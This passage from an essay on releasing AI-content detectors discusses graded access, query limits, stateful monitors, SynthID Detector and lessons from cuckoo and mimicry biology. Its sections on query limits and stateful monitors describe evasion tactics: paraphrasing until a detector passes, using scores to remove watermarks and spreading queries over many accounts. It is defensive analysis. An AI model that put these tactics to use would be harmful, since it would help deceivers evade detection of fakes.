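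Under the proposal, a few trusted organisations would share the most powerful trained models. Civil society hubs would get weaker versions, which the owner would host, limit and monitor. The proposal's example of a hub is First Draft News, a nonprofit that worked against misinformation. Each hub would vet people in its network and give them access, funding and training. It would have an incentive to admit as many people as it could, but would lose its own access if it vetted them carelessly.

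A hub would send content to a stronger detector if the content could do enough harm. Suppose fact-checkers send a hub 10,000 items in a month and it passes on the 100 that could do the most damage. The strongest detector then returns 100 results instead of 10,000, and an evader who wants to learn from them has to make something alarming enough to be passed on. The hub has to choose by potential harm, because if it passed on only what the weak detector flagged, the strong detector would never check a fake that beat the weak one.

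Under graded access, a fake video of a president gets the best analysis available, while a teenager whose classmate has faked a video of her gets the weak detector, the easiest one for the classmate to beat.

The proposal also works only if the two detectors fail on different fakes. If the weak detector is a cut-down copy of the strong one, a fake that passes one is more likely to pass the other. A text watermark with one public and one secret key largely avoids this. In tests by Milis and colleagues, evaders who stopped replacing words once the public detector no longer flagged a text usually left enough of the watermark for the provider's full test to find. Evaders who kept editing escaped the full test more often.

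### Verdicts without scores

Withholding scores denies evaders step-by-step guidance, which can matter a great deal when they edit a text word by word. Milis and colleagues let evaders replace 10% of the words in texts carrying one common watermark. This removed the watermark from 1.5% of texts when evaders had no feedback from the detector, 1.6% when they had its verdict, and 72% when they had token-level scores.

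However, these evaders used the verdict only to decide when to stop. Others can learn more from a series of verdicts. In the early 2000s, the music industry's Secure Digital Music Initiative let the public query a watermark detector without explaining how it worked or supplying unmarked recordings. *3D Gaussian Splatting Watermarking Should Be Scenario-Driven and Threat-Model Explicit* (2026) reports that attackers repeatedly found the answers were often sufficient to evade it. A file of computer code may have only 10 to 30 places where an edit could disturb a watermark. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) notes that an evader can change these step by step and query the detector after each change, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of places.

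*HaloMark* (2026) tested how much attackers gain from seeing a detector's scores as well as its verdicts. It studied watermarks on embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent texts or images. With 20 yes-or-no answers, an attacker could make the detector miss 98.6% of the watermarked vectors. The scores still separated most watermarked vectors from unmarked ones (AUROC 0.93), presumably because the attack had moved each vector only just past the cut-off, so an expert who could see the scores could still have picked out many of the altered vectors. When the attacker could see the scores too, 64 queries brought AUROC down to 0, meaning that every watermarked vector scored lower than every unmarked one. This is good evidence for giving the public verdicts and keeping scores for vetted experts.

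Honest users who see only "detected" can't tell whether the evidence is borderline or overwhelming. A fact-checker deciding whether to call a politician's video fake needs to know which it is.

### Query limits

*HaloMark* recommends accepting fewer than 100 queries a day from each source and setting the false positive rate at one in 10,000. Someone who submitted unmarked items at that pace for 30 days, hoping that one would pass as marked, could expect about 0.3 successes. The limit is much less effective against attempts to remove the mark. If an attack takes 20 queries per item, an attacker could still remove the mark from four items a day.

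Paraphrasing takes even fewer queries. The evaders in Milis and colleagues' experiments generated increasingly random paraphrases and kept the first one that passed, so each text needed only a handful of checks. A student with one essay could do this under almost any daily limit. A propaganda operation that checked 10,000 posts five times each would need 50,000 checks. With a limit of 20 checks per account per day, that would take 250 accounts ten days. Query limits are therefore much better at stopping mass evasion than one person with one text, unless the operation finds a single edit that works on all its posts.

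Limits also hinder people who test detectors. A researcher checking an advertised false positive rate of 0.1% might need 10,000 human-written texts to see about ten false flags. At 20 checks a day, that would take 500 days.

### Queries spread over many accounts

An evader can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed monitoring what people submit as well as how often. Their monitor saves each account's recent queries and compares new ones with them. A run of nearly identical images suggests somebody is altering one image step by step, and the service can then close the account. They judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would use up. A similar monitor, designed to stop people from copying a model by collecting its answers, forced attackers to open as many as 65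 accounts to copy one, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

Needing sixty-five accounts is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get, as when each requires a passport rather than a new email address. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with everyone else's and refuses any that are too similar, instead of relying on account bans. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for its daily reset would need about three years. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used attacks that adapted to such monitors and raised success rates against them from almost 0% to almost 100%.

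These monitors would also be harder to use on a public deepfake checker. When a video goes viral, thousands of honest people may upload copies that differ slightly in cropping or compression. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns of the same problem with stills from a security camera, which a monitor may mistake for an attack. A checker that refused near-copies would turn people away when they most needed it. It could instead give every near-copy the same answer as the first, which would give an evader no new information. But a genuine photograph and a version with one AI-edited face are also near-copies, and they need different answers.

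Monitoring also requires the provider to see what people submit. *VOW* (2026) describes a way to check text for a watermark without revealing the text to the provider. This would suit people with confidential material, but it prevents the provider from noticing that someone is submitting the same text over and over with small changes.

### Identity checks and delayed bans

Chen and colleagues assume that there is some barrier to opening an account, such as needing a credit card or a phone number. A stricter identity check makes extra accounts harder to get, but it also excludes people who lack the right documents. Others, such as a dissident checking a video of police violence, may have good reason not to leave a record.

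The owner can also hide what gave an evader away. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account after a random number of further queries, so the evader can't tell which query triggered the ban. The evader gets some extra answers in the meantime, and an honest user banned by mistake is unlikely to find out why. A platform that delays labelling a fake faces the same trade-off, and people also keep watching the fake until it is labelled.

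### Random answers, updates and public stand-ins

*HaloMark* also tested a detector that adds random noise before returning a result. The noise makes answers unreliable for evaders close to the cut-off, but it also affects everyone else. The detector's success rate on legitimate watermarked vectors fell from 99% to 73%. This makes added noise a poor choice for a public tool, because all users would miss about a quarter of the marks in order to confuse a few evaders.

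Updating the detector burdens honest users less, but it gets harder over time. Gowal and colleagues expect several versions of SynthID's watermark to be in use at once, and the detector has to recognise them all. This takes more computing power and complicates each decision, and new versions may inherit weaknesses from old ones. Updates can also change the result for an unchanged file, so a court relying on a result would need to know which version produced it.

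Images, like text, lack a secure watermark that anyone can check. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a scheme is theoretically possible but found it impractical to build. For now, an owner can instead release a public detector and keep a second test private. To guard against forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that Google could keep a database of fingerprints of the images it generates and accept an image as its own only if it carries the right watermark and matches a fingerprint. A forger who fooled the public detector would still fail the private check. But storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so Google would eventually have to delete old entries and could then no longer confirm that those images were its own.

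### SynthID Detector

Google's SynthID Detector shows how an owner can combine several of these controls and loosen them over time. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced the website on 20 May 2025. Google gave early testers access and opened a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The tool looked for the watermark in content from Google's own models and highlighted the parts of a file most likely to contain it, including areas of an image. Google planned to add text and video within weeks.

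Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site now also recognises SynthID marks in media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Apple will follow.

The public gets less detail than Google announced for the testers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the result is either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected". For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the mark, but for images it no longer shows where the mark is. The site accepts 20 file formats, none of them for text. The segments help a journalist see whether someone has inserted an AI-made scene into real footage, but they also show an evader which parts of a video need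 more work.

Rijo also describes a daily cap on checks and terms that ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of it for 24 hours. That would be long enough to recognise near-copies submitted from several accounts on the same day, if Google uses the fingerprints for that purpose.

Users of Google's AI detection tool must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A Google representative confirmed that there were no alternatives (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The requirement excludes people who avoid all three companies, but it probably won't stop many evaders, since most people already have one of these accounts.

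The daily cap may also be easy to get around, because the site is only one of several places to check for SynthID. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app together handle more than a million checks a day. Unless Google counts a person's checks across all of these, an evader who reaches the limit on the site can keep checking in the Gemini app.

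The effect of the October opening is hard to measure because evaders could already get verdicts on Google's content from the Gemini app. Rijo reports that the app began checking videos in December 2025 and that people had used its verification feature 50 million times by May 2026. If watermark removal became more common after 7 October, that alone wouldn't show that the site was responsible.

### Stolen accounts and leaks

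Vetting users doesn't help if someone steals a vetted user's password. In one of Leibowicz and colleagues' scenarios, Nation-state Nancy has software on a *New York Times* reporter's laptop that records what the reporter types. She uses the reporter's password to check whether a detector will catch her next campaign. Google notices the sudden rise in traffic, emails the reporter and locks the account, but Nancy keeps the answers she already has. Google might not have seen a rise in traffic if she had checked five videos instead of five hundred.

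The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each has a 2% chance per year of losing a password to an evader, the chance that at least one does is 10% with five organisations and 64% with fifty. Admitting as many people as possible therefore conflicts with keeping evaders out. A hub that loses its access after one mistake will probably favour applicants it already knows.

Supporters of graded access can reply that a stolen hub password opens only a weaker detector, and only until the owner notices. But Leibowicz and colleagues propose that the trusted organisations at the top share the trained models themselves. They acknowledge that an owner who shares a model can't know whether an evader has compromised one of the recipients, and a leak of the weights would be permanent.

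The owner could avoid this by hosting the strongest detector too, so that partners send their cases to it instead of running their own copies. But partners that can't safely upload their material then couldn't use it, and they may need it most.

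## What mimicry in nature shows about staying ahead

The arguments for secrecy, openness and graded access depend on what happens once evaders adapt. Release policy matters much less if a detector fails for good within a month than if its owner can keep up with evaders for years. AI detectors are too new to have a long record, but biologists have studied much older races between mimics and the species they deceive.

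Many of these studies concern brood parasites, birds such as cuckoos that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* notes that brood parasitism evolved independently in seven lineages of birds. A host can lose its whole brood, because parasitic chicks often kill the host's young, push them out of the nest or take most of the food. Many hosts therefore throw out eggs that look foreign, and parasites whose eggs resemble the host's leave more offspring.

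The parasite's egg is the mimic, the host's own egg is the original, and the host is the discriminator.

### Why hosts accept some foreign eggs

A host could get rid of nearly every cuckoo egg by throwing out anything slightly odd, but its own eggs vary too. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes this problem for reed warblers, which will throw out some of their own eggs if their rules are strict but may accept any cuckoo egg if the rules are lax.

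In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve turned this trade-off into a general theory of acceptance thresholds. A discriminator compares what it sees with an internal template and rejects anything that differs by more than some threshold. When originals and mimics overlap in appearance, no threshold can accept every original and reject every mimic. A stricter threshold rejects more of both. The best threshold depends on how often the discriminator meets a mimic and how much harm each kind of error does.

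Suppose a bird lays four eggs. A visiting cuckoo removes one and lays its own, and if the host accepts the cuckoo egg, the cuckoo chick kills the host's remaining three. A lenient host detects 60% of cuckoo eggs and wrongly throws out one of its own in 10% of nests no cuckoo has visited. A strict host detects 90% but makes that mistake in 50% of unvisited nests. The table gives the average number of its own chicks each host raises if nothing else goes wrong.

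| Share of nests a cuckoo visits | Host that accepts everything | Lenient host | Strict host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.92 | 3.86 | 3.48 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.48 | 3.34 |
| 40% | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.18 |

When cuckoos are rare, the host does best to accept every egg, even though it could recognise most of the foreign ones, because most of its mistakes would be rejections of its own eggs. Similarly, when a teacher checks essays that are nearly all written by humans, most of the mistakes would be human essays flagged as AI-written.

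Real hosts adjust their thresholds for accepting eggs. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes an experiment in which great reed warblers that had already found an obviously foreign egg in the nest were more likely to eject a close imitation, which inexperienced birds usually accepted. Seeing a cuckoo near the nest also makes hosts of several species stricter. By contrast, the Oriental reed warblers in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* accepted every closely matching egg. One explanation is that an unsure bird has more to lose by throwing out its own egg than by keeping a foreign one.

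The theory has a good record. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cited it and found 45 that derived a hypothesis directly from it. The results agreed with the theory in 79.5% of these, agreed partly in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. Reeve was one of the reviewers, and more than three-quarters of the tests concerned just one of his six models. In one of the failures, paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp made more errors of both kinds, perhaps because the parasite had interfered with their ability to recognise nest-mates.

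A parasite can also change its host's threshold for rejecting eggs. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that eject cuckoo eggs, and Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that the magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs, even though the cuckoos' mimicry has not improved. An evader might similarly make a school more lenient by fighting every flag through a long appeal.

### Originals that move away

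An original can also escape its mimic by changing, which biologists call chase-away evolution. The host doesn't have to intend the change. Hosts whose eggs look least like the parasite's make fewer mistakes in telling them apart and raise more chicks, so their kind of egg becomes more common.

Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, looked for this in southern Zambia, where the cuckoo finch lays in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler. They compared 414 prinia eggs with 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020, using photographs to measure the complexity of each egg's pattern. The measure combines six traits, including the number of markings and how much they vary in size and position. They weighted these traits so that the difference in complexity between a foreign egg and the host's clutch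 best predicted whether the host would reject the egg.

Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs. If the two species were in a race, both should have evolved more complex eggs, the cuckoo finches' by approaching the prinias' and the prinias' by moving away. Complexity did rise across the two species, but the gap between them hardly changed. On a logarithmic scale, it averaged 0.46 for eggs from 1970 to 2002 and 0.42 for eggs from 2012 to 2020, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A statistical classifier using complexity alone assigned 72% of the historical eggs and 70% of the current ones to the right species, where guessing would get 50%. The mimics had changed over several decades without becoming measurably harder to recognise.

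The study is correlational, so something other than the race could have changed both species' eggs. Dixit and colleagues think predators and climate are the most likely alternatives, but doubt both. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt largely by smell and body heat, and a warmer climate should favour eggs with fewer markings, because dark markings absorb heat.

The historical sample is also small, with 82 prinia eggs and 34 cuckoo finch eggs. The margins of error around the 72% and 70% are each about eight or nine percentage points, which leaves room for a real change in either direction. The team's best estimate was that cuckoo finch eggs gained complexity about 0.4% a year faster than prinia eggs. That difference was not statistically significant, but one version of the analysis came very close. The prinias may be slowly falling behind, but after 50 years any loss was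 still too small to detect.

### Signatures

A cuckoo's eggs can match the host population's eggs almost perfectly and still fail in most nests. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found hardly any consistent difference between the eggs of the African cuckoo and those of its host, the fork-tailed drongo. The average background colours were too close for a drongo to tell apart, and only one of the pattern measures differed clearly. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of the cuckoo eggs and 67% of the drongo eggs. The researchers occasionally overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

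Each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life. It may be white or reddish brown, and plain, speckled or blotched. To judge a doubtful egg, she only has to decide whether it looks like hers, so she doesn't need to know what drongo eggs look like in general. Biologists use the term "signature" for a trait that stays constant within one individual and varies between individuals, so that no single mimic can match everyone.

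To estimate how well this works, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, choosing a similar-looking one where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of the replacement eggs. The team used these results to build a model in which the chance of rejection rises with the difference between two eggs across five measures of pattern. They then paired a randomly chosen real cuckoo egg with a randomly chosen drongo egg 1,000 times, and the model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When the team gave the model one average cuckoo egg and one average drongo egg, as if neither species varied, the predicted chance of rejection fell to 35.9%.

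These figures are predictions, and the sample contained only 28 cuckoo eggs. The pattern differences explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' responses. The contrast between the two predictions is more trustworthy than either one alone, because both come from the same birds and the same model.

If a female African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year and hosts reject 93.7% of them, only 1.26 are accepted. After losses to predators, she produces about one fledgling every four years. Yet African cuckoos are still fairly common. A discriminator can stay far ahead of a mimic for a very long time without eliminating it. An evader who can produce fakes easily may accept such odds, since 630 out of 10,000 fake posts would get through at the same rejection rate.

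Signatures can also ease the trade-off between the two kinds of error. The zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, lays eggs of six types, which combine a blue or white background with pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed another cisticola's egg in each of 90 nests. The hosts rejected 51 of the 52 eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 of the same type. They threw out one of their own eggs only once.

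If a host species lays n equally common types of egg, a parasite that lays at random matches its host one time in n. A host that rejects only the other types never throws out its own eggs, however many types there are. With six types, about 17% of foreign eggs would get through. Using real cuckoo finch eggs, the team estimated that 15% would get past zitting cisticolas and 35% past prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. The study compared only four host species, so something else about zitting cisticolas could explain part of their success.

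In standard signal detection theory, a discriminator cannot tell apart two populations that look identical. The cisticola can still recognize a foreign egg because it remembers its own eggs, which gives it information that the population as a whole does not. Similarly, even if human and AI writing became indistinguishable in general, a teacher might still notice that an essay was unlike a student's other work.

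A good signature has to be both consistent and distinctive, and few hosts seem to manage both. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Species with parasites did not have significantly more variation in each separate trait, but they combined traits less predictably. If every blue egg has large spots and every white egg has small ones, a parasite faces two kinds of egg. If colour and spot size vary independently, it faces four, though neither trait has become more variable.

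Among the parasitised species, those with the most unpredictable combinations also had the least consistent clutches. One explanation is that a host with either defence gains little from adding the other. Another is that the physiology that makes patterns vary greatly between females also makes it hard for one female to repeat a pattern within a clutch. The evidence that this relationship is specific to parasitised species is weak, and fell short of statistical significance when Caves and colleagues allowed for how closely the birds were related.

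### Better discrimination or more varied originals

A host that faces good mimics can become better at noticing small differences, or it can lay eggs that differ more from other females' eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens measured both in three Zambian warbler species in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (2011). They placed other females' eggs in 221 nests and combined ten measures of colour and pattern into a single distance for how much any two eggs differed. They compared how discriminating the hosts were using the distance below which only a quarter of the rejected eggs fell.

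| Host | Average distance between different females' eggs | Distance that triggers rejection | Predicted rejection of real cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | No known parasitism at the site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, including prinias and red-faced cisticolas. Prinias lay the most varied eggs but are the worst at telling a similar foreign egg from their own. Red-faced cisticolas lay the least varied eggs and are the best at telling them apart, and the two defences work almost equally well. A very discriminating host is more likely to throw out an unusual egg of its own, while varied eggs may be worse camouflaged or less protected from the sun. The rattling cisticola is intermediate in both respects, and Spottiswoode and Stevens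 think it is probably a former host that won its evolutionary arms race with the cuckoo finch.

The percentages are rough. The team had only seven cuckoo finch eggs from red-faced cisticola nests, and the 2026 study by Dixit and colleagues implies that prinias reject about 65% of cuckoo finch eggs, not 49%. But the pattern suggests that making the originals easier to tell apart from one another may improve detection as much as making the detector more sensitive, without requiring the detector to treat small oddities as suspicious.

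Such a defence can also fade when birds no longer need it. People have introduced village weavers to places without their usual parasite, the diederik cuckoo, and there the eggs of different females became more alike. Caves and colleagues cite two studies of introduced populations and say the change took 100 to 200 years.

### What happens when the discriminator learns

Individual hosts can also change their behaviour within days. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, tested this on American robins, a host of the brown-headed cowbird. They put a model egg painted like a cowbird's in some nests and one painted like a robin's in others. A day later, they added a deep blue egg to every nest, a type robins normally reject about half the time. Robins that had been given the cowbird-like egg rejected 18 of 23 blue eggs, while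 the others rejected 9 of 20.

Xu and colleagues then modelled how such learning affects the race over many generations. In their model, each host lays two clutches and may discard the largest egg if it is much larger than the next largest. Size stands for any visible trait. A host that discards an egg in its first clutch becomes stricter in its second, and the odder the egg was, the stricter the host becomes.

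With stronger learning, hosts evolved stricter thresholds. When cowbirds were scarce, with two for every hundred hosts, this also led their eggs to evolve a closer match to the hosts' eggs. But when learning was very strong, cowbird eggs evolved to be smaller than the hosts' eggs. The hosts were still looking for unusually large eggs, so they became more likely to throw out their own, and evolution began to favour more tolerant hosts again.

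This outcome depends on the host rejecting eggs that are unusual in only one direction. A host that discarded any unusual egg, large or small, would be harder to fool. But some real hosts do have one-sided rules, such as the thrushes Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe, which reject eggs browner than their own but tolerate bluer ones. A text classifier that penalises words AI models overuse could have the same weakness, since an evader who avoided those words altogether might produce text that scores as especially human.

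The hosts in the model also learn from every egg they discard, whether or not it was a cowbird's. A company that retrained its detector on texts the detector had flagged would make a similar mistake, because it would be labeling the false positives as AI-written. Retraining on known errors, as Pangram Labs does, avoids this but requires someone to find out whether a person or an AI wrote each text.

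Learning what the original looks like also carries a risk. Ruiz-Raya and Soler note that a young host bird may learn to recognize a parasite's egg as its own if the egg is in the nest when the bird first breeds. Detector developers who collect supposedly human writing from the web face the same problem, because AI models now produce some of it.

### From eggs to AI content

In this comparison, an AI-written essay is the mimic, a human-written essay is the original, and a detector or the teacher using it is the discriminator. The analogy is useful, but it fails in several ways that matter to the question of releasing detectors.

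The most important difference is feedback. A cuckoo finch lays in prinia nests without looking for eggs that match hers, and she can't change the look of her next egg after a host rejects the last one. The population adapts only because surviving chicks pass on their mothers' kind of egg. An evader with access to a detector can revise the same fake fifty times in an afternoon. The egg studies show how long hosts can keep detecting mimics that adapt over generations, but access to a detector lets evaders adapt with much less delay.

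Hosts and AI detectors also differ in who is harmed by their mistakes. A host suffers from both kinds of mistake, so natural selection tends to push its threshold towards a balance between them. When a detector wrongly flags an essay, the student suffers, while the teacher and the company that sold the detector may lose nothing. There is no reason to expect their threshold to minimise the combined harm unless appeals, contracts or laws make them bear some of it.

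Human writing and faces don't diverge from their imitations as prinia eggs seem to. A politician's face stays the same after a generator learns to reproduce it. Some writers may drop phrases that readers associate with chatbots, but developers can train the next model on what those writers produce. Other people may pick up phrases from chatbots, which makes human writing more like the imitation. A classifier of ordinary writing or faces therefore has to distinguish an original that changes little from an imitation that gets closer to it.

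People have signatures in the biologists' sense. A teacher who has several of a student's supervised essays can compare a new one with them, much as a drongo compares a doubtful egg with her own. But a drongo's eggs all look alike, whereas a student may write very differently in an exam and in a personal essay. Unlike a cuckoo, an evader can also imitate a particular individual. A student could give a language model her own old essays to imitate, much as Thorat and Caines did with other people's writing. Deepfakes of a politician are made from recordings of that politician, so the forger starts with a copy of the signature. Personal comparison is most useful when the evader has no good samples or the person has habits that are hard to copy.

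The cryptographic signatures that cameras attach to files are much harder to imitate. A drongo's signature is safe only because a cuckoo can't choose which nest to match, whereas a camera's stays safe even from someone who has seen thousands of signed photographs. Replacing a leaked key also changes, in a single step, what a forger has to imitate. But many genuine photographs are unsigned, so a newsroom that rejected every unsigned one would discard a great deal of real evidence.

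Watermarks put the identifying mark on the mimic instead of the original, as if someone had stamped the cuckoo's eggs before she laid them. The defender designs the mark and can change it with a new key. An evader only has to damage the mark and doesn't have to resemble any particular original.

### Predictions for AI detectors

The egg studies suggest three conditions under which a discriminator can stay ahead. They don't account for the disadvantages of closer mimicry, which may stop the mimic from improving even when the discriminator does nothing.

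1. Detection lasts longer when the defender can move the original or the mark. Providers that change their watermark or signing keys should be able to recover from attacks that depended on the old key, at least for new content. Classifiers of ordinary writing and faces should lose accuracy as generators improve, unless their owners retrain them. A classifier that kept its detection rate for years without retraining, at the same false positive rate and against each new generator, would be strong evidence against this prediction.

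2. Detection works better when originals have individual signatures and the discriminator knows them. Comparing an essay with the same student's earlier work should catch more imitations than comparing it with human writing in general, at the same false positive rate. The advantage should shrink when the evader has good samples of the student's writing. If it is absent even when the evader has none, human writing is probably too inconsistent for this defence.

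3. A discriminator stays useful only if it adapts at least as fast as the mimic. Access to a detector lets evaders adapt faster, so release should do the most damage to detectors that their owners seldom update, and less to those that owners retrain or give new keys often. If evaders beat seldom-updated private detectors just as quickly and cheaply as public ones, then access makes less difference than the case for secrecy assumes.

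## How the cost of mimicry limits the mimic

The egg studies show how well hosts recognise mimics, but a mimic may also stop improving because the drawbacks of a closer match outweigh the benefits. An evader who rewrites an AI essay until no detector flags it may end up with a worse essay, and building a tool to do the rewriting takes money and skill.

Biologists have studied such limits mostly in Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species resembles one that predators avoid, as hoverflies resemble wasps. The wasp is the original, the hoverfly is the mimic, and the bird that tries to tell them apart is the discriminator. The bird's painful mistake is attacking a wasp, which corresponds to a detector flagging an essay that a person wrote.

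### When a closer match costs too much

In *The evolution of mimicry under constraints* (2004), the biologists Øistein Holen and Rufus Johnstone modelled mimicry as a game in which closer resemblance also puts the mimic at some disadvantage. A fly that looks more like a wasp might, for instance, be worse at attracting mates. The best level of accuracy for the mimic depends on how readily predators attack, which in turn depends on how common and how accurate the mimics are. Holen and Johnstone looked for outcomes in which neither mimics nor predators would gain by changing.

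Holen and Johnstone predict that accurate mimicry benefits mimics least when they are very common or the original is only weakly defended, because predators then have good reason to attack even a perfect lookalike. Under these conditions, either all the mimics stay crude or the species splits into several forms. A split is more likely if the mimics meet predators often or are bad at escaping from them. Accurate mimicry should be more common when mimics are rare and the original is dangerous.

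A simplified example shows how a mixture of mimics and non-mimics can last. Suppose a bird gains one meal by eating a fly and loses the equivalent of three when a wasp stings it. With 100 wasps around, a bird that attacks anything resembling a wasp breaks even when 300 flies look like wasps. Birds leave the lookalikes alone when there are fewer than 300, so another fly would gain by looking like a wasp, but above 300 that advantage disappears because attacking becomes worthwhile. In a population of 1,000 flies, about 300 would be accurate mimics, and the other 700 would avoid the drawbacks of mimicry. If a sting set the bird back only half a meal, only about 50 flies would be mimics.

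Fake product reviews may have a similar limit. As AI writes more of the convincing reviews on a site, readers trust convincing reviews less, so money spent on making a fake review more convincing earns less.

Surprisingly, the model also shows that sharper discrimination can sometimes favour cruder mimicry. One possible reason is that the predator becomes good enough to see through even an imitation that takes many resources to produce, so the mimic does better to save them.

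### Mimics that are good enough

Mimicry can stay crude even if greater accuracy has no disadvantage. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013) reviewed 11 explanations for imperfect mimics in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* and found the most support for relaxed selection. A predator that fears the original avoids anything that might be it. Once a mimic is close enough for the predator to avoid it, further improvement gains it almost nothing.

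Relaxed selection predicts the crudest mimics where the original is dangerous and mimics are rare, while Holen and Johnstone's model predicts them where the original is nearly harmless and mimics are common. Both predictions can be right, despite seeming to conflict, if accuracy is most valuable somewhere between those extremes. In the invented example below, the drawbacks of accurate mimicry reduce a fly's chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

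| Predators' fear of the original | Crude mimics eaten | Accurate mimics eaten | Change in survival from accuracy, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | +50 points |
| Severe | 10% | 5% | −5 points |

Hoverflies give each theory some support. According to Gilbert (2005), accurate mimics of wasps and bumblebees in ancient British woodland were rarer than the insects they resembled, while crude wasp mimics were 4 to 19 times as numerous as wasps. That fits Holen and Johnstone's prediction about common mimics. But the crudest mimics also resemble wasps, the most noxious of the originals Gilbert compares, as relaxed selection would predict. Neither comparison is a controlled test, because the species differ in other ways. For example, flies can imitate bumblebees largely by changing the colour of their hair, which Gilbert suggests is easier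 than changing the body markings, as wasp mimics must.

### A test with electric shocks

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested relaxed selection by showing 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels. In the originals, each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue. That chance varied from 20% to 80% among the mimics, so some looked just like originals and others were obviously too blue or too yellow.

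Participants first studied 36 labelled examples of each kind. They then saw 30 rectangles one at a time and chose whether to attack each one. They gained a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking an original. Each attack on an original also set off a wristband. Depending on a random draw at the start, it either vibrated or gave a mild electric shock, about as unpleasant as the static shock from a car door.

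People who risked a shock let cruder mimics escape than people who risked a vibration. The share of blue pixels in the mimics they skipped was 5.6 percentage points further from 50%. They also hesitated longer before attacking a close mimic.

Pike and Burman also expected the shock to protect the originals better than the vibration did, which would have confirmed that participants took the shock more seriously. This prediction failed, as the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Participants skipped 93.3% of the originals, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment was also small, and earlier studies of animals had given mixed results. In one, great tits that had learned to avoid very bitter prey spared slightly more of its mimics, but the difference was not statistically significant.

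If the result holds for detection, a teacher who could lose her job over a false accusation will let through cruder AI essays than one who risks only an awkward conversation. Evasion attempts made without access to the detector should therefore succeed more often against the more cautious teacher, so access would help evaders less.

### What the discriminator notices

A predator may spare a crude mimic because it can't see the difference or because checking isn't worth the risk. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using printed insects partway between a fly and a wasp. Wild great tits first learned that dishes marked with a printed fly held a mealworm and those marked with a printed wasp were empty. The researchers then added dishes marked with the in-between insects, all containing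 mealworms. After about ten days, the birds were opening even the dishes marked with a three-quarters wasp before those marked with a replica of a real wasp. A wrong choice wasted only a little time, so the birds had good reason to act on any difference they could see.

Praying mantises were much easier to fool. They treated a half-wasp like a wasp, though the team tested only eight of them. Jumping spiders needed a three-quarters wasp before they were equally cautious. In another experiment, chicks responded mainly to an insect's colour and, to a lesser extent, its size. Shape and pattern mattered less, so a mimic hunted by such birds could have an inaccurate shape and pattern at little risk.

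An evader with access to a detector can save effort in the same way, by finding out which features the detector responds to and changing only those.

Taylor and colleagues found no advantage in inaccurate mimicry, but this doesn't count against Holen and Johnstone. The experiment used printed insects, so it measured how much protection accuracy gives but not what a living fly would give up for it.

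McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested whether walking like an ant makes it harder to look like one, using Australian spiders and insects that imitate ants. If it did, the species that walked most like ants should have had the least ant-like bodies. They found no sign of this across the 15 species with data on both. Fifteen species is a small sample, and mimicry could still harm the animal in other ways, such as by slowing its growth.

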